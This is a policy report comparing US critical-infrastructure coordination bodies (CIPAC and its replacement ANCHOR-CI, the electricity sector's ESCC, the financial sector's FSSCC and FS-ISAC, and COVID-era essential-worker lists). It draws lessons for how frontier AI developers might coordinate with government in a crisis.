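Published accounts contradict one another on how ANCHOR-CI's legal protections compare with CIPAC's. Smart Cities Dive reported that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, concluded that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the exemption from transparency law as a key difference between the two frameworks.

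Judging by the two frameworks' founding documents, the exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is not new, and FDD is right that it has survived. In CIPAC's 2022 charter, the Department of Homeland Security used section 871 to exempt the council's activities from FACA. In the July 2026 notice, which CyberScoop quotes, the Secretary "hereby exempts ANCHOR-CI from The Federal Advisory Committee Act".

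CIPAC never protected companies from lawsuits, so ANCHOR-CI did not remove that protection. Section 871 covers only FACA, and the 2015 law is what protected companies when they shared threat information.

Many people who used CIPAC still believe it provided these protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health industry's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on "the legal protections built into the old CIPAC framework" to speak candidly. He may have been thinking of the FACA exemption, or of the separate laws that companies used alongside CIPAC. Either way, his concern is reasonable, because a company that reveals a serious weakness in a private meeting could still face a lawsuit or an investigation over it. ANCHOR-CI does not change that. Only Congress could, and so far it has extended the 2015 law only for short periods.

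Companies' beliefs about the law also affect what they share, even when those beliefs are wrong. If lawyers in an industry think that a protection has disappeared, they will tell their clients to share less. CISA could correct some of these misunderstandings with little effort by publishing a plain statement of what ANCHOR-CI covers and which other laws companies should use to protect their documents.

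### Fewer barriers, but members the government picks

Supporters of the new design argue that the old one kept industries too separate. The former CISA official in CyberScoop gives the example of a flaw in a cloud service, which could harm hospitals, pipelines, factories and banks at the same time. Under CIPAC, each industry would have discussed the flaw mainly in its own council. This criticism is slightly overstated, because CIPAC also had a cross-sector council, but ANCHOR-CI allows for several, each built around a particular threat.

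FDD also sees an advantage in letting CISA choose the members. The agency could gather the right people quickly when a threat appears, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives. It could bring in companies whose failure would do the most damage. A group of industry advisers to CISA pointed out in 2022 that some sectors were much better able than others to contribute to national work on risk. CISA could also admit newcomers that an established council had kept out.

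Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, is more cautious. He told CyberScoop that membership should not depend on the favor of a particular agency or administration. He said he wanted a partnership, "not something that is completely operated and mandated by the government". The notice left it unclear how the director would choose members and how much say the other SRMAs would have.

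This worry seems well founded. Companies had spent nearly two decades building a relationship with DHS when it closed CIPAC with little explanation. Under ANCHOR-CI, the department can also remove a single company and leave the rest of the council in place. Councils exist largely so that companies can tell officials when a plan is bad, and a member that expects to need CISA's approval again may be slower to do so. An AI developer in a public dispute with the administration would have particular reason to worry.

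The two sides mostly argue about different parts of the design. DHS could have created cross-sector councils and still let industries pick their own representatives. FDD, which broadly supports the change, recommends that CISA publish its eligibility rules, let sectors nominate people and explain its decisions. Those steps would remove much of the danger while keeping the new kinds of council.

Large companies could be invited to a sector council, an industry council and several regional ones, on top of the ISACs and emergency planning bodies they already belong to. Small utilities do not have the staff to take part in so many. Unless CISA gives each council a distinct job, the same few well-resourced companies may fill the seats.

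### Progress by December 2026

By early December 2026 it was unclear which councils CISA had approved under ANCHOR-CI, or whether any covered AI. The July announcements described what CISA could create. The idea of a council on AI threats came from the former official in CyberScoop, who offered it only as an example.

CISA has started to approach important companies directly. In November it said it had identified about 100 vital infrastructure companies for targeted talks on improving their security, according to Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. It does not need ANCHOR-CI for this if it talks to each company separately. In its October strategic plan, as Geller reported, CISA also gave special attention to supply-chain security and promised guidance on the risks of depending on outside suppliers. The task force that brought CISA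 and the technology industry together on supply-chain security was one of the first activities to stop when CIPAC ended.

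## What has the electricity industry's council delivered in emergencies?

Government advisers often use the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) to show other industries what a sector council can achieve. Its members are chief executives, who can send their companies' repair crews to another state or commit money without asking a superior. *Strengthening Regional Resilience*, a 2013 study by the President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, called their involvement "a game changer" and recommended similar partnerships in water, transport and communications.

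The council's record in emergencies is good, but other factors explain some of its success. Utilities were lending each other crews decades before the council existed, and Congress has given the federal government strong powers over the grid. The council's best-known success, the response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, also came before the council took its present form.

### A council of chief executives

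The *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023) sets the council's membership at 27. The heads of three trade associations sit on the council and appoint most of the other members, including one co-chair each. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) represents investor-owned companies, the American Public Power Association (APPA) represents publicly owned utilities, and a third association represents rural cooperatives. The clean power industry has one seat and Canadian electricity companies have two.

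The United States had more than 3,200 electricity providers, according to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Critical Infrastructure* (2015), so most rely on an association to speak for them. A few small utilities have seats on the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. Its April 2026 roster includes the head of the municipal utility in Wakefield, Massachusetts, along with the heads of Duke Energy and Pacific Gas & Electric.

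Seven staff members from the three associations run the secretariat. The charter describes the council as a "non-advocacy" organisation, but the associations lobby for the industry, and the advisory panel said this lobbying makes officials wary of them.

The Department of Energy, the sector risk management agency, leads the matching government council. In a crisis, the executives also deal with the White House, other Cabinet departments and federal law enforcement. As of 2015, the full council met three times a year. A working group of operations and technology chiefs spoke by phone every month to follow up on its decisions.

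The council grew out of concern about cyberattacks. The industry already had a sector council, but the industry's chief executives had little contact with the government. According to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017), an informal group of them met the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security in July 2012 and received a classified briefing that September. Hurricane Sandy struck the following month. In September 2013 the industry reorganised its existing council and put chief executives in charge.

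The council continued after DHS closed CIPAC in 2025, but Lotto (2026), speaking for public power utilities, told a House subcommittee in January that losing CIPAC's protections was a problem. ANCHOR-CI has since replaced those protections. However, the CISA director controls its membership, which could conflict with the associations' right to choose the ESCC's members.

### Who calls whom in a crisis

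The ESCC's emergency playbook came out of GridEx II, a November 2013 exercise in which more than 2,000 people practised responding to a combined cyber and physical attack on the grid. Thirty-one senior executives and officials then discussed the decisions they would have to make. They realised, for example, that attackers who destroyed large transformers could cause very long outages, because the industry had no big stockpile of spares. Afterwards, industry and government began writing down how they would communicate and allocate scarce resources.

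When a storm is coming, a utility first asks its mutual assistance network for crews. According to an overview for state energy officials (Schepis, 2019), these networks pass information and requests for support to the council, which then coordinates with senior federal officials. The council's executives deal with problems that a repair manager cannot solve, such as whether to restore a damaged site at once or preserve it for investigators, and which customers should get power back first.

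The chief executives' call is one of several. The American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Playbook* (2024) also lists calls run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a call on public messaging, and a call for electricity companies, banks and telecommunications companies.

Under the ESCC's charter, ordinary meetings should have ten business days' notice if possible, but the co-chairs can call an emergency meeting at short notice. The council's public summary of the playbook gives no deadline for the first call. During Sandy, daily calls began the day before the storm reached the coast.

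Most power cuts never reach this level. The Energy Department sorts energy emergencies into three tiers, and in the mildest tier, companies fix the problem with little or no government help, according to the National Governors Association.

### Hurricane Sandy, 2012

Sandy made landfall near Atlantic City, New Jersey, on the evening of 29 October 2012. Outages peaked over the next two days at about 8.5 million customers in 21 states. A customer is an account, such as a household or a factory, so many more people lost power. New Jersey's Public Service Electric & Gas had 2.2 million customers, and more than 1.9 million of them lost power, according to T&D World's *Hurricane Sandy*.

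By the morning of 2 November, about 3.6 million customers were still without power (U.S. Department of Energy, *Hurricane Sandy Situation Report # 10*, 2012). By the afternoon of 6 November, the number had fallen to 930,783, or 11% of the peak (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012). A second storm the next day cut off power to more than 150,000 additional customers.

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of Response to Hurricane Sandy-Nor'easter and Recommendations for Improvement* (2013). Citing EEI, it reports that 80 utilities from across the country sent 67,000 people to help. Within two weeks of landfall, crews had restored power to 99% of customers, excluding those whose buildings were too badly damaged to reconnect.

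In some places, most of the line workers came from outside. The Long Island Power Authority had 535 on the island and brought in another 5,737, according to T&D World's *Long Island Power Authority's Sandy Response*. The New Jersey utility had 1,300 line workers from other states waiting before the storm arrived.

### What the executives and officials settled

Chief executives and the Energy Department's leaders spoke every day, and the Secretary of Energy joined them. President Barack Obama joined one call before landfall. Tom Kuhn, then head of EEI, told Utility Dive that the President wanted electricity restoration treated as a first-responder issue and would have "no tolerance for red tape".

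As a result, officials classified utility trucks as emergency responders for the first time, so they could get priority for scarce fuel. Federal and state agencies quickly waived rules that would have slowed repair crews at state borders or stopped them from moving heavy equipment. Officials also arranged for snow ploughs and tree-clearing teams to go ahead of the utility trucks.

At Obama's request, EEI placed an employee in FEMA's national coordination centre for ten days, so that agencies had one person to ask about the industry's needs. That helped arrange military flights from the West Coast. Three federal agencies that sell power from government dams contributed 235 staff and about 200 pieces of equipment. Two of them had never before helped investor-owned utilities as part of a federal emergency response.

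The calls also helped set priorities. Fuel terminals and refineries needed electricity before they could supply petrol, so the Energy Department worked with utilities to reconnect them early. An administration official later told the advisory panel that requests from the field were often confusing or contradictory, but that a chief executive on the phone could "cut to the heart" of what was needed.

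### What went wrong

The Energy Department's review also said that institutions had fallen "far short" in some areas. Officials did not know which petrol stations had fuel or when terminals could deliver more. Crews repaired the electricity and fuel systems one after the other when they should have worked on both at once, which prolonged the outages. Some utilities gave such poor estimates of when power would return that residents could not decide whether to go home.

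Mutual assistance had limits too. Because nobody knew exactly where Sandy would hit, many utilities kept their crews at home until the danger had passed. American Electric Power was one of several that could not send crews when Con Edison, the New York City utility, asked for them before the storm. Its chief operating officer said it was unrealistic to expect every utility to part with crews four days before the storm's path was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013). Many state officials did not understand how the mutual assistance networks worked, which caused confusion as crews passed through their states.

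Outside experts gave mixed assessments of how well utilities had prepared. David Wright, who led the national association of state utility regulators, told the Lincoln Daily News (2012) that utilities were not all equally ready. Mansoor, of the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, thought planning had been good because utilities did not run short of workers or parts. Utilities probably did have enough of both over the recovery as a whole, but Con Edison's failed request shows that crews were not always available when a utility first asked for them.

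### How much was due to the council?

The repair crews came through mutual assistance, and utilities would have sent many of them without any call to Washington. The executives helped the crews travel and get fuel, and they brought in federal help. That probably saved time, but it is hard to say how much, because there was no comparable storm without this coordination between government and industry.

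It is also unclear how far a formal council was involved. The advisory panel credited the Joint Electric Executive Committee, the ESCC's direct forerunner, and said it had formed between July and October 2012. The ESCC's history says the committee first convened in January 2013, after the storm. Both accounts say chief executives had met Cabinet secretaries in the summer of 2012, so they at least knew whom to call. Sandy is therefore better evidence for building those relationships in advance than for any particular council structure.

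The panel's praise was not fully independent. Michael Wallace, who chaired its 2015 study, was a retired electricity executive, and by 2017 he sat on the ESCC's steering committee. The Energy Department's review was more critical, but the department had helped lead the response it was assessing.

### Two hurricanes and a pandemic

Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017 were an early test of the reorganised council. According to the Edison Electric Institute's *From Superstorm Sandy to Today*, more than 10,000 workers responded to Harvey in Texas and Louisiana, and more than 60,000, including the affected companies' own staff, responded to Irma in five south-eastern states.

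Regional mutual assistance groups organised the crews. They held back workers on the East Coast during Harvey in case they were needed for Irma, and used new software to match crews with utilities that asked for help. After Sandy, EEI had created a national procedure for sharing out crews in the largest disasters, but the industry did not formally activate it for Harvey or Irma.

The ESCC led the talks between chief executives and the government and joined daily calls with other sectors. Restoring power to oil and gas facilities was a priority on those calls, and utilities coordinated directly with refineries. This suggests the industry had learned from Sandy, although EEI was describing its own members' work.

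During COVID-19, electricity companies had to protect the few workers they could not easily replace. Some grid operators had control-room staff live on site, isolated from their families, so that an outbreak would not leave the controls unattended. Companies could arrange this themselves, but they all faced similar questions at about the same time, and the council helped them share answers.

Early in 2020 the council formed a team that grew to more than 300 volunteers from electricity, gas and nuclear companies and the federal government. Within days the team produced a guide to operating through the pandemic, which it revised through to a tenth version. The guide advised utilities to watch for school closures and test shortages, and to coordinate with unions and local health offices. The council also held twice-weekly calls with senior officials, according to Daily Energy Insider's *ESCC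 crucial link between government, electric power industry during COVID-19 crisis*. The federal list of essential workers, which helped staff travel during lockdowns, was a separate effort.

This may be a better example of the council's own contribution than Sandy, because the industry had no existing network for pandemics that could have done the same work. But it is hard to know how many companies changed their plans because of the guide.

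### Lending cyber experts

The ESCC has tried to extend mutual assistance to cyberattacks. Its Cyber Mutual Assistance programme is about ten years old and has more than 190 members, which together serve over 85% of US electricity and natural gas customers.

The American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026) explains how it works. A utility joins for free, signs a non-disclosure agreement and names a coordinator. After an attack, it can ask the other members for advice, staff or equipment. They can refuse, and the utility reimburses the costs of those that provide emergency help. Members also receive threat briefings and warnings about attacks on other members.

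Neither the APPA's account nor the council's 2026 brochure reports how often utilities have asked for emergency help, or what happened when they did. The membership figures show that utilities think the programme is worth joining, but not that it works in an emergency. The programme may not have been severely tested. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, no cyberattack had cut off customers' power in North America as of July 2023.

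The programme could also run short of experts in a large cyberattack. Most storms leave utilities in other regions undamaged and free to send crews, but a flaw in widely used software could threaten utilities everywhere on the same day. Each might then keep its experts at home, as many kept their line crews before Sandy.

Quick warnings may be more useful in that case. In 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects internet traffic, the ESCC brought chief executives together to discuss it. The advisory panel found that companies across the industry then acted quickly. But in GridEx VII, a 2023 exercise in the same series as GridEx II, participants found that industry and government still needed more resilient ways to communicate during a large attack, Daily Energy Insider reported.

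### What the law adds

The ESCC cannot order a utility to do anything. The federal government can, mainly under three parts of the Federal Power Act.

| Provision | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | In wartime, or in an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment | Lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to connect their systems temporarily and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity |
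| Section 215A | When the President declares a grid security emergency because of a cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm, or the imminent danger of one | Lets the Secretary order measures to protect or restore critical parts of the grid, for up to 15 days at a time |
| Section 215 | At all times | Makes NERC's reliability and security standards binding on companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid |

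Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, directs the Secretary to consult industry bodies, including the ESCC. An ordinary hurricane would not count as a grid security emergency, so the section would not have applied to Sandy even if it had existed at the time.

NERC began as a voluntary body and became a regulator in 2006, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It can send security alerts and require companies to report what they have done about them. Its standards do not cover the local lines and poles that storms often bring down. Utilities answer for those mainly to state regulators or local boards.

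The industry does not present the council as a substitute for these rules. Aaronson (2026), testifying for EEI, told a House committee that the grid's defence has three main parts: mandatory standards, partnership with government, and preparation for recovery, which includes mutual assistance. The council belongs mostly to the second. It can concentrate on unusual problems partly because it does not have to persuade members to take basic precautions, which the standards already require.

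### Would this work for AI developers?

Most utilities are regulated monopolies. An Ohio utility loses little by helping one in New Jersey restore power, because the two don't compete for customers. Utilities' grids are also connected, so a failure on one can spread to others. Frontier AI developers do compete for the same customers. If one had to withdraw a model during an emergency, its rivals could gain business, which would make their advice to the government harder to trust.

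Utilities also own similar equipment, so a line worker from another state may need a safety briefing and a local guide but already knows how to replace a pole. AI developers use some of the same cloud services and open-source software, so their security staff could help one another with an ordinary break-in. But diagnosing a model that was behaving dangerously might require access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or its training methods. A developer would be reluctant to show those to a competitor, even under a non-disclosure agreement.

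Utilities can also fund preparation more easily than AI developers can, because regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs through customers' bills. A utility's chief executive can approve spare transformers or a long exercise and expect to get the money back. An AI developer has no captive customers to charge. It could still afford to attend meetings and lend a few experts, but it would have less reason to pay for expensive precautions that mostly benefited others.

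The oil and gas industry belongs to the same energy sector as the utilities and works with the same department. After Sandy, the Energy Department found that the industry had no equivalent of the utilities' mutual assistance network, and partly blamed competition and antitrust law. An administration official told the advisory panel in 2015 that the ESCC's approach did not work for oil and gas, whose companies are mostly international and face more antitrust problems. Frontier AI developers resemble oil companies more than utilities in these respects.

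The comparison does not rule out an AI council. Some electricity generators compete with one another, and the same official thought antitrust problems were difficult but "not insurmountable". There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than utilities, so their chief executives could all join one call instead of being represented by associations.

The ESCC's direct line between chief executives and senior officials, its joint exercises, and its practice of placing an industry employee in the government's emergency centre would be the easiest parts to transfer to frontier AI. None of these depends on having a monopoly or interchangeable equipment. They require staff to do the work between meetings. In the ESCC's early days, executives and officials agreed on so many tasks that they could not keep up, and progress began to "bog down".

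## How does the financial sector coordinate in a crisis?

Banks, like AI developers, compete with one another for customers more than utilities do. They still warn one another about attacks, rehearse disasters together and follow a common scheme for protecting account records. But banks also have supervisors who can order them to fix their systems and a central bank that can lend to them in an emergency. AI developers have neither, so a council may help them less if the banks' success is due mainly to their supervisors and central bank.

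### Three bodies and the Treasury

Financial firms founded the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) in 2002, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* (2025). The non-profit's members include financial institutions and trade associations, and it represents the industry on policy. Garcia (2015) told Congress on the council's behalf that its mission also includes coordinating the response to a crisis. In 2003, the council expanded its urgent alerts from about 70 institutions to 8,000 within six months, according to CU Times' *Security of financial infrastructure top priority in disasters* (2003).

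FSSCC is more open about lobbying for its members' interests than the electricity industry's council. In March 2021, for example, its representatives gave three bank regulators their views on a proposed rule for reporting cyber incidents (Rehrig, 2021, *Meeting with Representatives from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council*).

The regulators have their own body, the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), which is the sector's government coordinating council. FBIIC's *Mission and History* traces it to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when financial regulators needed secure communications and a plan for using them in an emergency. It has 18 members, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and associations of state banking and insurance supervisors. Under FBIIC's *Financial Services Sector Government Coordinating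 Council Charter* (2025), the members meet at least six times a year and decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the Treasury, which chairs the committee, can go ahead alone but may not use the other agencies' names.

The sector shares threat information mainly through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). The industry formed FS-ISAC, the first ISAC, in 1999, after a 1998 directive from Bill Clinton. Nelson, then its head, told a Senate committee in 2018 that it had about 7,000 member organisations and that its members, sponsors and partners funded it. By January 2025 it represented about 4,600 institutions in the United States alone.

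The Treasury is the sector risk management agency and works with all three bodies. It asks FSSCC for the industry's position on policy and uses FS-ISAC, of which it is a member, to reach thousands of firms quickly. It also nominates bank staff for security clearances and runs exercises. The office responsible for this work had about 30 staff in 2024, according to the Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024).

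### From the first alarm to the first call

A bank that discovers a serious breach must tell its federal regulator within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). It can also voluntarily warn FS-ISAC, anonymously if it prefers. FS-ISAC treats the two reports as separate. A regulator needs to know what happened to the bank, while other banks mostly need to know how the attacker got in.

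FS-ISAC's *All-Hazards Framework* (2019) divides the response into three stages. In the first, firms pool and verify what they know. According to its *Incident Response*, FS-ISAC sends an alert and opens a chat channel for all members, and sometimes a second one for the firms directly affected. It may also arrange a call at short notice where people with first-hand knowledge of the incident or the attacker brief the members.

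In the second stage, firms work out how far the damage could spread by looking at how many institutions have a problem, which services have stopped, and whether one failure could cause others. If the whole system may be in danger, a much smaller body called the Core Executive Response Group meets. Regulators, the Treasury and a few important financial organisations take part.

This group tries to agree on what has happened, how serious it is, which policy problems need attention first and what to tell the press. It does not carry out the response or tell its members what to do. After the call, a bank's executives might understand the danger much better, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether to disconnect from a supplier.

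In the third stage, crisis teams manage the consequences. They identify what firms need most, ask for help from other industries such as electricity or telecommunications, and track which transactions are getting through. Afterwards they review what went wrong and revise the playbook.

Meanwhile, the regulators follow their own protocol through FBIIC so that banks don't get conflicting messages from the Federal Reserve and the SEC. The Treasury connects the regulators with the National Security Council and the other agencies involved. However, each agency keeps its own powers, and the most important decisions are made outside the joint calls.

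| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a bank must repair a weakness in its systems | The bank's federal or state supervisor |
| Whether to lend to a bank that is short of cash | The Federal Reserve |
| Whether to stop trading in shares | The exchanges and the SEC |
| Whether to extend a reporting deadline for futures brokers | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) |
| How to pursue the attackers | The Justice Department, including the FBI |
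| What technical help to offer the victims | The Department of Homeland Security, mainly through CISA |

The industry practises these steps often. Hogsett (2023) told Congress that it had held more than 40 exercises through FSSCC and FS-ISAC by March 2023, with scenarios such as destructive software, a pandemic and the failure of a large supplier. Hogsett was speaking for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks.

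### Attacks on bank websites, 2012 to 2013

In September 2012, attackers began launching denial-of-service attacks on large American banks almost every week. These attacks flood a website with so much traffic that customers cannot use it. In 2016 the Justice Department charged seven Iranians who had worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The indictment listed 46 victims, most of them financial companies, and at least 176 days of attacks up to mid-2013. At times hundreds of thousands of customers could not access their accounts online, but the attackers did not steal account data.

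FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high" on 19 September 2012, and banks exchanged technical details of the attacks through the center. Sharing was well suited to these attacks because the attackers moved from one bank to another and often announced their targets. A bank that had not yet been hit could learn what traffic to block.

Much of what kept the banks' websites up was extra network capacity and filtering services, which the banks would have bought anyway. The government was slower to share what it knew. In April 2013, seven months after the attacks intensified, the FBI gave bank executives temporary security clearances so it could brief them on its investigation.

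### Two suppliers fail, 2023 and 2024

On 31 January 2023, ransomware hit a division of ION, a software company whose products brokers use to process trades in futures and other derivatives. The attack affected 42 clients, some of which had to process trades by hand. Brokers could not send the CFTC accurate data on time, so the agency stopped publishing its weekly report on traders' positions for three weeks.

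Within days, a Treasury official said the attack on ION did not threaten the financial system as a whole. That reassurance was useful, but FIA, the futures industry's trade association, did much of the practical coordination, holding calls with brokers, exchanges and clearing houses. ION had to repair its own systems, and brokers would have switched to manual processing without being told.

Industry bodies can do more once a company that has been attacked says it is safe to reconnect. Customers who reconnect too soon may let the attacker into their own systems, but if each customer demands different proof of safety, the company could stay cut off long after it has fixed the problem. In December 2025, FSSCC and a securities industry association published an updated framework for reconnecting firms, according to ICBA's *Risk Summary Report* (2025). The Treasury has also led work on reconnection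 with other G7 countries.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Some bank employees could not log in, but US stock exchanges opened as usual. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American banks had direct losses of more than $1 billion, second only to those of healthcare companies.

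CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers one at a time. FSSCC and FBIIC could not have sped up the repairs much. In an outage like this, a body such as FS-ISAC is most useful in the first hour or two, when it can tell thousands of security teams that they are dealing with a bad update and not an attack. Without it, the teams would still have found out from CrowdStrike or the news, though perhaps later.

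In both cases, the failure started at a supplier rather than a bank. Trouble with an AI model would probably reach the financial system the same way.

### The warning about Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to warn the banks about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for their trade association's meeting, which made it easier to gather them quickly.

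Banks were especially worried about an outage that would stop them sending money. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings about threats to the country's payment systems had helped draw Bessent's attention to AI.

Published accounts of the meeting do not mention a role for FSSCC or FBIIC. Bessent and Powell could call the banks directly, and people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the whole financial system. The meeting took place after CIPAC ended and before ANCHOR-CI began, but a briefing did not require either framework.

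Twelve days later, FS-ISAC made its main public contribution, the *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), which gave financial firms nine recommendations. It advised them to fix known flaws immediately, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and to assume that attackers would exploit every flaw. It also advised them to set repair deadlines in days rather than weeks and to replace software that its makers no longer supported.

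FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* later shortened those deadlines to "hours or days" and drew on lessons from members that had access to frontier models. It also added advice that banks using AI should not let a model hold passwords or act directly, and should have a person approve any action that could move money or destroy data.

The largest banks would have heard about Mythos without the meeting, because Anthropic announced its restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, on the same day and JPMorgan was already a partner. But the meeting made it much harder for chief executives to leave the matter to their security departments. The advisories probably made more difference to smaller firms, which had no access to the model and had not been invited to the Treasury. No one can tell from the meeting or the advisories how many flaws the banks repaired as a result.

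### Sheltered Harbor

In exercises with the government in the mid-2010s, banks considered what would happen if an attack destroyed a bank's customer records and its ordinary backups. The bank would not know whom to pay, even if it had plenty of money. Customers of other banks might then panic and withdraw their money.

The industry set up Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit scheme for protecting account data, through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). Each night, a participating bank copies its essential account data into a standard format, encrypts the copy and stores it in a vault cut off from its main network. Nobody can alter the copy afterwards. If the bank's systems and normal backups fail, it can load the data onto another platform, arranged in advance, so that customers can see their balances and access their money.

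This suits competitors because they do not have to show one another anything. Each bank keeps its own vault or pays a service provider to keep one, and the banks share only the format and the rules. They also have a strong common interest, since a panic at one bank can spread to the others. By the scheme's own count, the banks that have joined hold most American deposit accounts.

Participation in the scheme is voluntary, but supervision encouraged banks to join. Examiners already expected them to plan for the loss of their data, and joining was a way to show that they had. FS-ISAC's *Resilience* lists an exercise that tests the scheme's procedures, but the scheme has not faced its real test, which would be a large bank losing both its records and its backups.

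### Complaints about slow and uneven sharing

Large banks tend to get information first. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America could test Mythos before its general release. A credit official at a Midwestern community bank told ProSight, a banking industry group, that smaller banks would probably handle the threat differently. FS-ISAC also restricts some of its crisis work. It says its Media Response Team, which helps keep firms' public statements consistent, is open only to communications executives from its top two membership tiers.

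Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and giving it to thousands of banks would have made it harder to keep from attackers. FS-ISAC published both of its advisories openly, so nonmember banks could also read what larger banks had learned. But a small bank with two or three technicians may not be able to repair its systems in hours, however good the advice is.

Another complaint is that firms can withhold too much information. FS-ISAC passes a member's intelligence to the government only if that member approves, and some victims share the technical details of an attack only with the firms directly affected. This can leave other banks exposed for longer. But if victims lost that control, many would probably disclose nothing until the law required it. The separate duty to notify regulators within 36 hours should at least ensure that the government learns of the most serious cases.

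Banks also complain that the government asks for more than it gives. Regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators' own systems leak bank data, but Pape points out that the memo containing this promise is unenforceable. In early 2025, FSSCC argued that a draft of the national plan for cyber incidents made too little use of private companies' capabilities (Livesay, 2025, *Financial services group*).

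Another criticism of the April meeting was that nobody wrote down what the officials said. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* argues that this could hurt the banks. If one later suffers a serious breach, its shareholders could claim that its directors ignored a warning from the Treasury Secretary, and neither side would have a record of what the warning was. The article proposes that agencies give each bank a confidential written summary and require that the summary go to the board's risk committee.

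Officials may speak more freely without a record, since written documents can turn up in lawsuits and limit what a supervisor can do later. But according to the article, the banks' lawyers will write their own versions anyway. A short confidential summary seems worth the small risk to avoid that, especially since banks that missed the meeting could then read the same warning.

### How much depends on supervisors and the Federal Reserve?

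Bank supervisors make cooperation easier even when they do not take part in it. Their examiners check banks' defences and can require them to fix weaknesses, so a bank that spends heavily on security knows its rivals must also meet a minimum standard. Regulators have also required banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks. Like the electricity industry's mandatory standards, these rules let the sector's voluntary bodies concentrate on problems that no bank can solve alone.

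That pressure may be weakening. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained to Bessent in June that the government was loosening supervision just as AI was making attacks more dangerous. She pointed to the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervisory staff by 30% and to a rule that two other regulators had proposed in October 2025. The rule would let examiners act on a weakness only if it was likely to cause a bank material financial harm.

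The regulators accept that poor cybersecurity could still meet this test. But it is very hard to show that a flaw no one has discovered or exploited is "likely" to cause a particular loss. If examiners wait for such proof, the sector will have to rely more on voluntary advice like FS-ISAC's.

Supervision can also discourage banks from sharing information. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that involves the Treasury. This is one reason to keep FS-ISAC separate from the regulators.

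The Federal Reserve's power to lend matters most when a disaster interrupts payments. On September 11, 2001, damaged buildings and telephone lines in New York stopped some banks from sending money that other banks were expecting. In *As the only Fed governor in DC on 9/11*, Ferguson (2026) recalls having to lead the central bank's response. The Fed announced that it was open and ready to lend, and by the next day its emergency loans to banks had reached about $45 billion. FSSCC and FBIIC did not yet exist, and no council of companies could have supplied that money.

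But lending cannot recover deleted records or repair software. The Treasury says its plan for the sector focuses on problems that capital cannot solve, such as an attack that disables critical systems. In such a case, the Fed's loans would give a bank time, and Sheltered Harbor would help it find out what it owed its customers. Lending had little effect on the outcome of the website attacks or the ION and CrowdStrike incidents.

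The financial sector's record therefore suggests that competitors on a council can warn one another quickly, and can agree on common standards when doing so reveals no trade secrets and a failure at one would hurt them all. It gives much less reason to think a council could make a reluctant member spend money or stop selling something, because in banking that is a supervisor's job.

AI developers could use some of these arrangements without a council of their own. Google Cloud already takes part in an FS-ISAC programme that connects banks directly with important suppliers during an incident. A developer whose models banks rely on could use a similar connection to warn them about a dangerous fault.

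## How were sector councils used to keep essential workers at work during COVID-19?

In March 2020, governors began closing workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19 and had to decide who could still go to work. CISA gave them a list of essential jobs within days. It could move that fast because it already had a set of sectors and regular contact with the companies in them. But those companies had a strong interest in staying open, and the list came to reflect that interest.

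### Three days to write a list

On 16 March, Donald Trump told people in critical infrastructure industries, "as defined by the Department of Homeland Security", that they had a special responsibility to keep working as normal. The department listed sixteen sectors but had not said which jobs in them were essential. Nurses obviously counted, but a company that made food packaging could not be sure that its workers did.

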